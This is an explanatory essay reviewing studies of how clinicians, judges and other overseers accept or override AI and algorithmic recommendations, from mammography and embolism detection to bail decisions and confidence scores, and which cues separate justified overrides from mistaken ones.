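### Mammograms that only AI flagged

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast-screening trial, two radiologists and an AI system each read every mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. The trial screened 54,991 women, and 5,489 of their mammograms went to discussion. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) compared the recall decisions by which of the three had flagged the mammogram.

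| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| Both radiologists but not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% |

The panel recalled women about a third as often when only AI had flagged them as when only one radiologist had. Among the women recalled, cancer was found more than six times as often in the AI-flagged group. The gap is smaller for invasive cancers alone, at 13% for the AI-flagged group and 3.07% for the radiologist-flagged group, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

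The 2.5% is low, even though two radiologists who agree should be right more often than one, because that row leaves out every mammogram that AI also flagged. Those mammograms contained most of the cancers. AI flagged 217 of the 235 cancers found, and at least one radiologist flagged 216, although the radiologists together flagged 601 more mammograms than AI did.

The figures don't show that the panel dismissed many cancers among the other 1,800 women whom only AI had flagged. The 22% cancer rate describes only the 86 women the panel chose to recall, presumably the ones whose mammograms looked most suspicious. How many more cancers it could have found depends on how likely cancer was in the next women it would have recalled. Had the panel recalled 14.2% of the AI-only group, it would have called back about 181 more women. It would have found about six more cancers if 3.4% of those women had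 cancer, as in the group that one radiologist flagged, and none if it had already recalled every woman with cancer.

Dembrower and colleagues also caution that the panel may not have distrusted AI at all. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports their point that the signs only AI detects may be less obvious to a radiologist. A panel that checks the area AI flagged and sees nothing has some reason to dismiss the flag. But two radiologists had already flagged nothing on the same image, so a third look is hardly an independent check.

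Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, would be better evidence. The panel was probably too sceptical of AI if these cancers were more common among women whose AI flags it had dismissed than among women whose radiologist flags it had dismissed. Dembrower and colleagues planned this analysis but published before the follow-up period ended. Another Swedish trial, MASAI, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with ordinary double reading, according to the health care journal AJMC. Those rates cover whole screening programmes, so they don't show how many dismissed flags were cancers.

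In a laboratory experiment, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that 227 radiologists examining chest X-rays gave AI's signals too little weight, according to Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*.

Doctors can also lose AI's help by not opening it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of an AI tool in an emergency department. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but the share of doctors using the tool fell from 68% to 30%. Each further hour on shift lowered the odds of opening it by 28%, which looks more like tiredness or lack of time than distrust. It is unclear how much harm this disuse did, because patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both the unit with the tool and the unit without it.

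### Cancers that AI did not flag

The opposite failure occurs when AI misses a cancer and clinicians then miss it too, though they could have found it unaided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment from July 2026 in which ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms, first unaided and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Forty of the mammograms showed cancer, and the tool missed 14 of them. Readers detected a median of 71% of those 14 cancers without AI and 39% with it.

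Eye tracking showed that, on the cancers AI had missed, readers' gaze settled on a point 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. This rate fell by only 6%, while sensitivity fell by nearly half, so a less active search seems unlikely to explain the whole effect. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and not reported it, like the students in the life-support simulation who opened every reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. The rate can't confirm or rule this out, because it doesn't show whether a reader looked at the cancer itself.

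The readers also did better on the 14 normal mammograms that AI had wrongly flagged. They correctly cleared 39% of these with AI, compared with 21% without it. On one of them, AI had marked three areas but scored them only 10 to 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did after seeing those scores. The low scores may have reassured them. The readers may also have been less inclined to recall anyone in the second round, which always used AI. That would raise the number of healthy women they cleared and lower the number of cancers they caught, even if they gave no special weight to the absence of an AI mark.

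Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports further limits, including the readers' brief experience with AI and the use of one vendor's software. The sample also makes AI look worse than it is likely to be in a clinic, since the tool missed 35% of the cancers in it. If AI instead missed one cancer in ten, a 32-point fall in sensitivity on those cancers would lower overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. To make up for that, AI would have to raise sensitivity on the other 90% by about 3.6 points, which is quite possible.

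This result is consistent with ScreenTrustCAD. In the first section's terms, the Swedish panel showed low compliance with AI's flags, and the readers in the experiment showed high reliance on the absence of flags. A radiologist could easily do both. In ScreenTrustCAD, however, the radiologists made their own readings before the panel met, so the absence of an AI flag could not have narrowed their search.

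### Moving towards AI's answer

Doctors misled by an AI reading don't always abandon their own judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The experts did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate in view. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

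With AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, or from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had only ten seconds. But laboratories also need to know whether a sample contains enough tumour cells for genetic testing, for which Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25%. In 38 of 560 estimates (7%), an expert followed AI from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side, and in 29 from the wrong side to the right.

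AI could improve the experts' estimates on average and still cause these errors because the experts roughly averaged their own estimates with AI's. A statistical model of their final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to AI's. An expert who correctly estimates 30% and then sees an AI estimate of 10% will tend to finish near 20%, on the wrong side of the threshold. Averaging is sensible when two estimates are about equally good and their errors are unrelated, but it will sometimes make a correct answer wrong.

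The 7% is a loose measure of automation bias. Experts who estimate the same image twice give somewhat different answers even without AI, and the study had no group that repeated the task unaided, so some of the 38 might have crossed the threshold anyway. But the 560 estimates include many in which AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate among cases where AI could do this kind of harm must be higher than 7%.

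Time pressure raised the weight experts gave to AI from 0.41 to 0.48. It didn't make harmful switches more common, but it raised their average error from 19.4 to 27.8 points. More experienced experts moved less towards AI.

### Physicians who could see the results

The experts in the pathology study were not told afterwards whether the AI had been right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians correct for a bad system once they see how their patients fare, in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

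The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group.

| | Label | Share treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
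| | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug does nothing | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Following the labels made them harder to disprove. A typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only three untreated for comparison. In the second experiment, the physician would see most treated patients recover, but would have few untreated patients to show that the treated ones would have recovered anyway. Still, physicians in both experiments could have compared treated patients across the two labels, and would usually have seen similar recovery rates.

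The experiments are weaker evidence about AI in particular because they had no comparison group that saw a human colleague's labels or worked without labels. Vinas and colleagues had also found the same pattern earlier in members of the public, using labels that were not presented as AI's. The physicians knew nothing about the disease except what they saw in the session, so it was reasonable to believe the labels at first. Their failure was to keep believing them after 60 patients. Doctors in a real clinic know more about the disease, but they often learn the outcome late or never.

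Physicians with some training in AI make such errors too. NEJM Clinician, a medical news service, describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. Those whose ChatGPT output contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

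### Five years of AI in a hospital system

Experiments last hours or weeks, but a hospital's radiologists may use the same AI system for years. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists interpreted between 2012 and 2024 for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. Eight sites in one American hospital system introduced AI between August 2019 and July 2022.

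When the AI system detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert, with a preview of the suspicious image. For the typical radiologist, though, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, so AI mostly acted as a second reader. Researchers had AI's verdict for 53,880 scans:

| | Radiologist found a clot | Radiologist found none |
|---|---|---|
| **AI flagged a clot** | 8.9% | 1.7% |
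| **AI flagged none** | 1.6% | 87.8% |

On average, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive verdicts and 97% of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative verdicts more readily. But radiologists who never saw the AI's verdicts would show a similar gap, because most patients have no clot. Suppose that 10% of patients have one, that the AI and the radiologist each detect 90% of clots and correctly clear 98% of other patients, and that their errors are unrelated. The radiologist would then agree with 97% of the AI's negative verdicts and only 75% of its positive ones.

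Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive readings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They consistently found clots in 2–3% of the scans the AI had read as negative.

Individual radiologists differed widely from the average. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected almost none of the AI's positive readings, while the most sceptical 5% rejected about half or more. Women rejected 11.6% and men 18.0%, and years of experience made no clear difference. Nobody can tell which of these groups was more accurate without knowing which patients had clots.

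Radiologists who moved the cursor over the AI's image for about 8% of alerts rejected 19% of its positive verdicts, and so did those who moved it there for about 45%. A group in between, at 26%, rejected only 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group ignored the AI, while the 45% group examined its evidence and found faults. If so, two departments could have the same override rate for opposite reasons. But moving a cursor over an image doesn't prove that a radiologist read it carefully.

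### Learning or complacency?

The fall in the rejection rate from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned when the AI was right, or that they stopped questioning it. The rate can't distinguish between these explanations, as an invented example shows. Suppose 85 of every 100 AI flags are real clots and 15 are false.

| | Real clots rejected | False flags rejected | False flags accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
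| First year | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Second year, if radiologists learned | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Second year, if they became complacent | 6 | 6 | 9 |

Radiologists reject 12 flags in both versions of the second year. In the complacent version, they are no better than before at telling real clots from false alarms, but they reject fewer of both. They miss nine fewer clots and wrongly treat nine more patients. Treatment thins the blood and can cause bleeding, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite death rates above 30% for untreated embolism and below 10% for treated. Complacency could therefore have helped patients while the AI was accurate. The danger is that complacent radiologists would go on accepting its flags if it became less accurate.

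Other explanations are possible, since the vendor improved the interface during the study, more sites joined, and the group of radiologists changed. If radiologists had merely accepted more of the same flags, they should also have diagnosed about two more clots per 100 scans, because AI flagged 10.7% of scans. The monthly diagnosis rate shows no such increase, but it varied between 7% and 14%, so an increase of that size could have gone unnoticed.

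Follow-up scans don't settle whether radiologists were right to reject AI's flags, because too few patients had them. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI reading, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had rejected AI's flag, 65.4% of the second scans showed radiologist and AI agreeing that there was no clot, and 30.8% showed them agreeing that there was one. That ratio favors the radiologists about two to one, but the percentages imply only about 26 patients, out of roughly 500 with a rejected flag. Those 26 are also a poor sample of the rest, since patients who were scanned again probably had continuing or new symptoms.

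A second scan shows the patient's lungs on a later day, when old clots may have dissolved, especially with treatment, and new ones may have formed. Even when the radiologist and AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one on only 36.1% of the second scans. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that AI had not flagged, both found none on 54.2% of the second scans, but the first diagnosis may still have been right because the clot could have dissolved by then.

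The second verdict isn't independent of the first either, since it comes from the same AI system and a radiologist who may have read the earlier report. The follow-up figures combine all the years, so they can't show whether rejections became more accurate between the first year and the second. To find out, experts who knew neither verdict would have to reread a random sample of accepted and rejected flags from each year.

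Death rates are weak evidence of whether AI helped patients. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe them as roughly unchanged, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% of patients before AI to 5.1% afterwards, more than chance would easily explain. The increase is also poor evidence that AI harmed patients, because the AI period included the COVID-19 pandemic and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%.

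### The legal risk of overruling AI

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention that radiologists may also have accepted more flags to protect themselves. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes mock malpractice cases, first published in 2025, in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of the mock jurors sided with the patient. When AI had missed it too, 50.0% did, according to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

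Jurors were more lenient when they learned how often AI was wrong. The share who blamed the radiologist for the missed bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when jurors heard that half of the AI's flags were false, apparently because they understood that a radiologist has to reject many flags from such a system. In a later mock case, 53% of jurors blamed a radiologist who had read the scan once without AI and then again with the AI's flag, compared with 75% for one who had read it only once, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*.

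The effect extends beyond American juries. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American and German adults and German physicians, who often advise courts as experts. Each person read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor accepted or rejected AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose, then rated from 1 to 7 how far other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

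When doctors gave the same unusual dose, German physicians gave an average rating of about 6.1 if AI had recommended that dose and 5.3 if AI had advised the standard one. Americans gave 5.2 and 4.7. German lay people rated the two cases almost equally. When AI recommended the unusual dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting its advice about equally. Overruling AI therefore seems riskiest when its advice matches ordinary practice.

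None of these people were deciding a real case, and Bettelheim notes that courts have set few precedents. In the radiology cases, the radiologist had always missed something serious. Real radiologists also reject many false flags, but those patients have no missed diagnosis to sue over. A radiologist who wants to avoid blame has good reason to order another test whenever AI raises a flag, even if she is nearly sure the flag is false. The mammography readers most needed to search harder when AI flagged nothing, but a radiologist worried about blame has less reason to do so then, because jurors are more forgiving when AI also missed the problem.

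### When AI is the better diagnostician

If an AI system is much more accurate than a doctor, the doctor will be wrong in most of their disagreements. This would be the case, for example, if the AI diagnosed 83% of a set of hard cases correctly, the doctor diagnosed 36% correctly, and their errors were unrelated.

Out of 100 such cases, the AI system would be right and the physician wrong in about 53, and the reverse would be true in about six. A physician who always preferred her own diagnosis would therefore be right in those six cases and wrong in the 53. If the same cases tend to be hard for both, she would be the only one who is right even less often.

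Even perfect choices between the physician's diagnosis and the AI's would raise accuracy only from 83% to about 89%. To come near that, when she and the AI disagreed, she would need to know something that made her own answer more than about nine times as likely as it first appeared. Confidence is unlikely to be enough, but noticing, for example, that someone had entered the wrong patient's blood results might be.

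She can still check AI's diagnosis, which would be wrong in 17 of the 100 cases. When the two diagnoses call for different treatments, a further test that separates them may be worth doing. If she skips the test and trusts AI, she may miss one of those 17 cases, but she is much more likely to be wrong if she trusts her own diagnosis instead.

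## Cues that separate justified from mistaken overrides

In the last example, there were 59 cases in which only the physician or only the AI system was right, and the physician was right in about six of them. To override the system well, she would need a way to recognise those six. A cue can help only if it is more common among justified overrides than among mistaken ones, and many of the things that lead people to override a machine do not meet that condition.

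Bail judges in the United States decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail before trial, and many see an algorithm's recommendation first. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed. The date of an election therefore helps predict whether a judge will override the algorithm, but not whether the override is right.

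The recommendation itself can have a similar effect. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared judges' decisions with and without a recommendation. Recommending leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, possibly because judges expect less blame for a release that the algorithm supported. Similarly, the features of an encounter that predicted whether pilots would obey TCAS did little to show whether the pilots or the system were right.

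### Facts the machine lacks

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case for overruling a formula. The formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but somebody then learns that he has just broken his leg. Overruling the formula is sensible here because a broken leg is easy to verify, nearly always keeps people at home, and was missing from the formula. Meehl thought such cases were rare and that clinicians should seldom overrule a formula.

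In *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write the algorithm's prediction as f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age and criminal history. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant facts outside the record and ε for noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness. Judges always have more information than the algorithm, but they predict better only if they gain more from U than they lose through ε. The review's examples of U are an expression of remorse and a gang tattoo, and a judge could misread either.

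When a software fault corrupted some risk scores in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare hotline workers made good use of facts that the scoring tool lacked. The workers decide which calls to investigate, and from August 2016 the tool scored the risk to the children from 1 to 20. Some scores were wrong mainly because database queries returned zeros instead of the correct values. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

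When the displayed score was 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the calls whose risk the tool had understated and about 30% of the others. The investigations supported these choices. More than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. There, some calls carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave them uninvestigated. Workers left 34% of all labeled calls uninvestigated, and 43% of those labeled by mistake.

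The workers could open the records that the tool had misread, so the missing facts were available on their screens. They may never have noticed that a score was wrong, since a worker who ignored the tool and read the file would have produced much the same pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues also used the tool's corrected score as the standard, so most of their evidence is about people compensating for a broken tool, which is easier than improving on one that works. A few recalculated scores may reflect information that emerged after the call, perhaps through the investigation, though De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the false zeros.

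*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges had an algorithm that worked, and they overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. By law, they were supposed to consider only whether a defendant might miss a court date or be arrested again, so the researchers could score them on a single outcome.

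It is hard to tell whether detaining a defendant was necessary, because a defendant in jail has no chance to commit the misconduct that detention is meant to prevent. Angelova and colleagues relied on the fact that cases reached judges more or less at random, so the defendants of judges who released nearly everyone showed roughly how all defendants would behave if released. By repeating this estimate for the defendants below each risk score, the researchers could work out how much misconduct the algorithm would have allowed if it had released the same share of defendants as a given judge. Because the release rates are equal, a difference in misconduct reflects which defendants were released, not how lenient or strict the judge was.

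About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than releasing the same number of people at random. The second figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points. On average, the judges' choices added 2.4 percentage points to the misconduct rate.

The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released then missed court or were arrested. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have missed court or been arrested, which would make them safer than the people the judges released. But an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change the 9% by about six points, so the judges may have been choosing almost at random rather than tending to detain the safer defendants.

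The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of facts outside its inputs. The researchers built a second algorithm that predicted judges' decisions from the recorded information alone. The stronger judges did better than this imitation of them, so whatever else they considered must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than theirs. ("Stronger" is a generous label here. It covers every judge with less than a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm, and so probably includes some who were.)

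The hotline workers restored information that the tool should have had, while the judges tried to predict better than a working algorithm. The judges usually relied on a short report they read before a hearing of less than five minutes. An override deserves more credit if the overseer can name a specific fact and show that the machine lacked it. Somebody must also know how often that fact changes the outcome, which is obvious for a broken leg but not for an expression of remorse.

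### The machine's stated confidence

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer. The score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. An overseer can then use the score to find the chance that an answer is wrong and compare it with the threshold for overriding. If the score is not calibrated, this comparison can badly mislead her.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve logic puzzles with AI advice. Calibrated confidence scores raised their accuracy by 20%, while miscalibrated scores raised it by only 2%, an increase that could be due to chance. People tended to accept wrong advice when it came with high confidence and reject right advice when it came with low confidence. Stated confidence therefore strongly affects whether people override advice, even when it is a poor guide to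 whether the advice is right.

People can learn to correct for a distorted confidence score if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw an AI system's answer about which colour was more common along with its confidence score, and judged whether the answer was right. The colours were equally common, so the confidence score was the only useful information. After each of 50 trials, participants learned whether they had judged correctly.

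| Stated confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Neither too high nor too low overall | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a wrong answer | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers modelled how participants translated stated confidence, c, into a believed chance that the answer was right, v:

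log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

b is a person's general trust in the AI system, and w is how strongly they respond to changes in its confidence. In the group shown confidence scores that were too high, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and w rose to about 2.8. A typical participant at first treated a stated 60% as about a 70% chance of being right, and by the end as about 32%. The true figure was near 1%, so they were still far too trusting. This did them no harm because the experiment counted both kinds of error equally, so any estimate below 50% led to the same choice. Excess trust would matter in a hospital or an insurer's office, where one error can be 20 times as bad as the other.

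Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants failed to exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

This setting was unusually good for learning because half of the AI system's answers were wrong and participants found out immediately. If only one answer in 50 is wrong, the insurer's reviewer would have far fewer errors to learn from, even if someone told her about every one. Her employer is in a better position to learn how reliable the scores are, because it can compare thousands of past scores with the results and give her a corrected figure. Even a badly overconfident score can be useful after this correction, provided that answers with higher scores are right more often.

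### The record on similar cases

A machine's record on similar cases can help an overseer decide which verdicts to doubt, but its overall accuracy can't, because it is the same for every case. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 272 participants that compared five ways of telling people how well an AI system performs. Stating the system's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but describing its performance on similar past cases did. These descriptions helped most when the system was confident but wrong, which is when a confidence score is misleading.

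The participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the system any better. An organisation that tested the display by asking people whether they found it informative might therefore reject a display that worked.

Suppose an AI system is right in 95% of common cases but only 45% of an unusual kind that makes up a tenth of its work. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so it makes 10 errors per 100 cases on average, and 5.5 of those fall among the 10 unusual cases. An overseer can't tell from the overall figure which cases to check, but one who knows the accuracy for each kind can catch more than half of the errors by checking only the unusual cases.

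Local records are often short, though. If the system was right in 9 of 10 similar cases, its true accuracy on such cases could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Widening the definition of "similar" brings in more cases, but they resemble the present one less. And two patients can match on every recorded feature while only one has an unrecorded condition that makes the system's result wrong.

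### The overseer's own record, experience and confidence

Some people are better at overriding than others, and past results can help identify them. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. After allowing for statistical noise, performance in the two halves correlated at 0.64 among the 54 judges with enough cases. For every percentage point by which a judge's expected misconduct rate exceeded the algorithm's on the earlier cases, the actual rate on the later cases was about 0.69 points higher on average.

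This is good evidence that skill at overriding exists and lasts. It is less useful for deciding which judge to trust, because even with hundreds of cases each, the estimates for most judges were too noisy to rank them reliably. A doctor who overrides a serious alert twice a month would take decades to build a comparable record.

The judges' skill had no clear relationship with their years of experience, a law degree, a past as a prosecutor or how often they overrode the algorithm. Former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be among the stronger judges. But the researchers tested eight traits, and even if none of them mattered, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one would look significant. With only 62 judges, the researchers could also have missed a modest benefit from experience.

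A high override rate is a warning sign in some jobs. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode a hiring test's recommendations made worse hires. The bail results are a reason not to assume the same of every job.

Experience doing the work without the tool may matter more than years of service. The hotline workers in Allegheny County had screened calls before the tool existed and knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who joined later would do as well, but they could not answer this with their data.

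An overseer's confidence may be nearly useless as a cue if AI has helped to produce it. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments in which some 500 people did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, apparently about the same research, reports that participants were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers. Confidence that is equally common in both cases is not evidence that an override is justified.

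The experiments mostly concern people who accepted an AI's answers. People who disagree with the AI might have a better sense of when they are right, especially if they formed their view before seeing its answer. An employer could test this cheaply by having overseers record their confidence at each override and later checking whether a sample of the overrides were correct.

### Effort and timing

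As with the students in the life-support simulation, failing to open the evidence is a stronger sign that an override is mistaken than opening it is that the override is justified. For example, if overseers open the evidence before 90% of their justified overrides and 60% of their mistaken ones, opening it raises the odds that an override is justified by a factor of 1.5, while not opening it lowers them by a factor of 4.

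Visible effort can also mislead. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who took advice from an AI system wrote more detailed answers, probably because its output was wordy, but they didn't check that output thoroughly and missed key information. A supervisor who took the length of their answers as a sign of care would have been wrong. The radiologists' cursor movements over the AI's image did not predict in any simple way whether they would override the AI, let alone whether they would be right to do so.

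A doctor who overrides an alert very quickly may be acting on reflex, or she may recognise a familiar false alert. Comparing how fast she overrides valid and false alerts of the same type would distinguish these explanations.

The timing of an override can be more revealing than its speed. Angelova and colleagues studied how judges behaved after hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The weaker judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, especially those who resembled the people usually arrested for such crimes, but no better at preventing misconduct. One shocking case is very weak evidence about the next defendant, so a burst of overrides just after it is worth reviewing. A hospital could look for the same pattern after a death on the ward.

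### The kind of alert and the reason given

The share of medication overrides that reviewers judged appropriate varied widely between types of alert, so the type of alert is a cue. The direction of the machine's error may matter too, but not consistently, so a pattern found in one workplace may not hold in another. The hotline workers were good at noticing scores that were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. Those judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but to go along with ones that were too low for violent offences.

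A stated reason can help distinguish justified overrides from mistaken ones if someone has checked how well that reason predicts the outcome. The weaker bail judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating risk factors that predicted a lot. When Angelova and colleagues asked judges what mattered in setting money bail, the stronger ones put more emphasis on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race.

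Those answers are self-reports, and setting money bail is only part of the decision. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider mental health, but the answers can't show that doing so would improve a weak judge's decisions. Good judges may happen to give that reason without it being why they decide well.

The value of a reason as a cue also depends on the type of alert, as "Inaccurate warning" showed for allergy and interaction alerts. A hospital that wants to use reasons this way should therefore score each one separately for each type of alert. Once doctors learn which reasons pass without review, they may start choosing those reasons to avoid it, which would make the scores out of date.

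### Agreement between sources

Two independent sources that agree are more likely to be right than either alone. If each is right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right in 56.25% of cases and both wrong in 6.25%. When they agree, they are therefore right 90% of the time. If the second source merely repeats the first, they are still right only 75% of the time.

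People don't always make this distinction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to decide whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the system's overall verdict. Others also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. The two assessments came from separate requests to the same model, and the researchers chose cars so that the overall verdict was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed.

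| | Separate assessments hidden | Separate assessments shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessments agreed** | | |
| Followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| **Assessments disagreed** | | |
| Followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Visible agreement made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, while visible disagreement changed almost nothing. Mishra and colleagues describe the disagreement as going unused, but ignoring it did no harm in this experiment because accuracy did not differ between the two cases. The participants' mistake was to be reassured by agreement. This was understandable, because they got no feedback and, in ordinary life, two assessments that agree usually do deserve more trust.

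Over the whole experiment, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so fewer than a third of their overrides were right. That is slightly better than the quarter that would have been right if they had overridden at random. Participants overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, so an override raised the odds that the advice was wrong by a factor of only 1.4. They made the right decision in 62% to 67% of trials, depending on what they saw, and would have reached 75% by following the AI system every time.

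Written explanations of the advice had a similar effect to visible agreement. They raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not clearly change how much wrong advice people caught. The explanations gave participants more of the system's reasoning but no new evidence about the car.

The participants were ordinary buyers, and three car experts had decided which prices were reasonable. Professional dealers might override more accurately, but they could just as easily mistake two outputs of one model for two independent opinions.

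### Combining cues

The table rates how well the evidence supports using each cue to judge whether an override is right. Several cues affect what people do more than that evidence warrants.

| Cue | Effect on whether people override | Value for telling whether they are right | Strength of evidence | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the machine lacks | Often a reason to override | High for a specific, verified fact with a known effect | Moderate, from two large field studies with contrasting results | People mistake noise for information |
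| Stated confidence | Strong | High if calibrated, low otherwise | Moderate, from experiments on puzzles and dots | Confident errors |
| Record on similar cases | Probably some | Promising | Limited, from one experiment | Few similar cases |
| Overseer's past results | Unclear | Useful for groups, less so for individuals | Moderate, from one large field study | Chance, when records are short |
| Overseer's experience | Varies between studies | No clear value | Weak | Long service looks like skill |
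| Overseer's confidence | Probably some | Low after using AI | Weak | Equal confidence in right and wrong answers |
| Evidence opened | No simple pattern | Not opening it counts against an override, and opening it adds little | Moderate, mostly from laboratories | Looking without taking anything in |
| Kind of alert and reason | Strong for some alerts | Useful where someone has checked local results | Moderate for medication, limited elsewhere | Reasons chosen to get past a screen |
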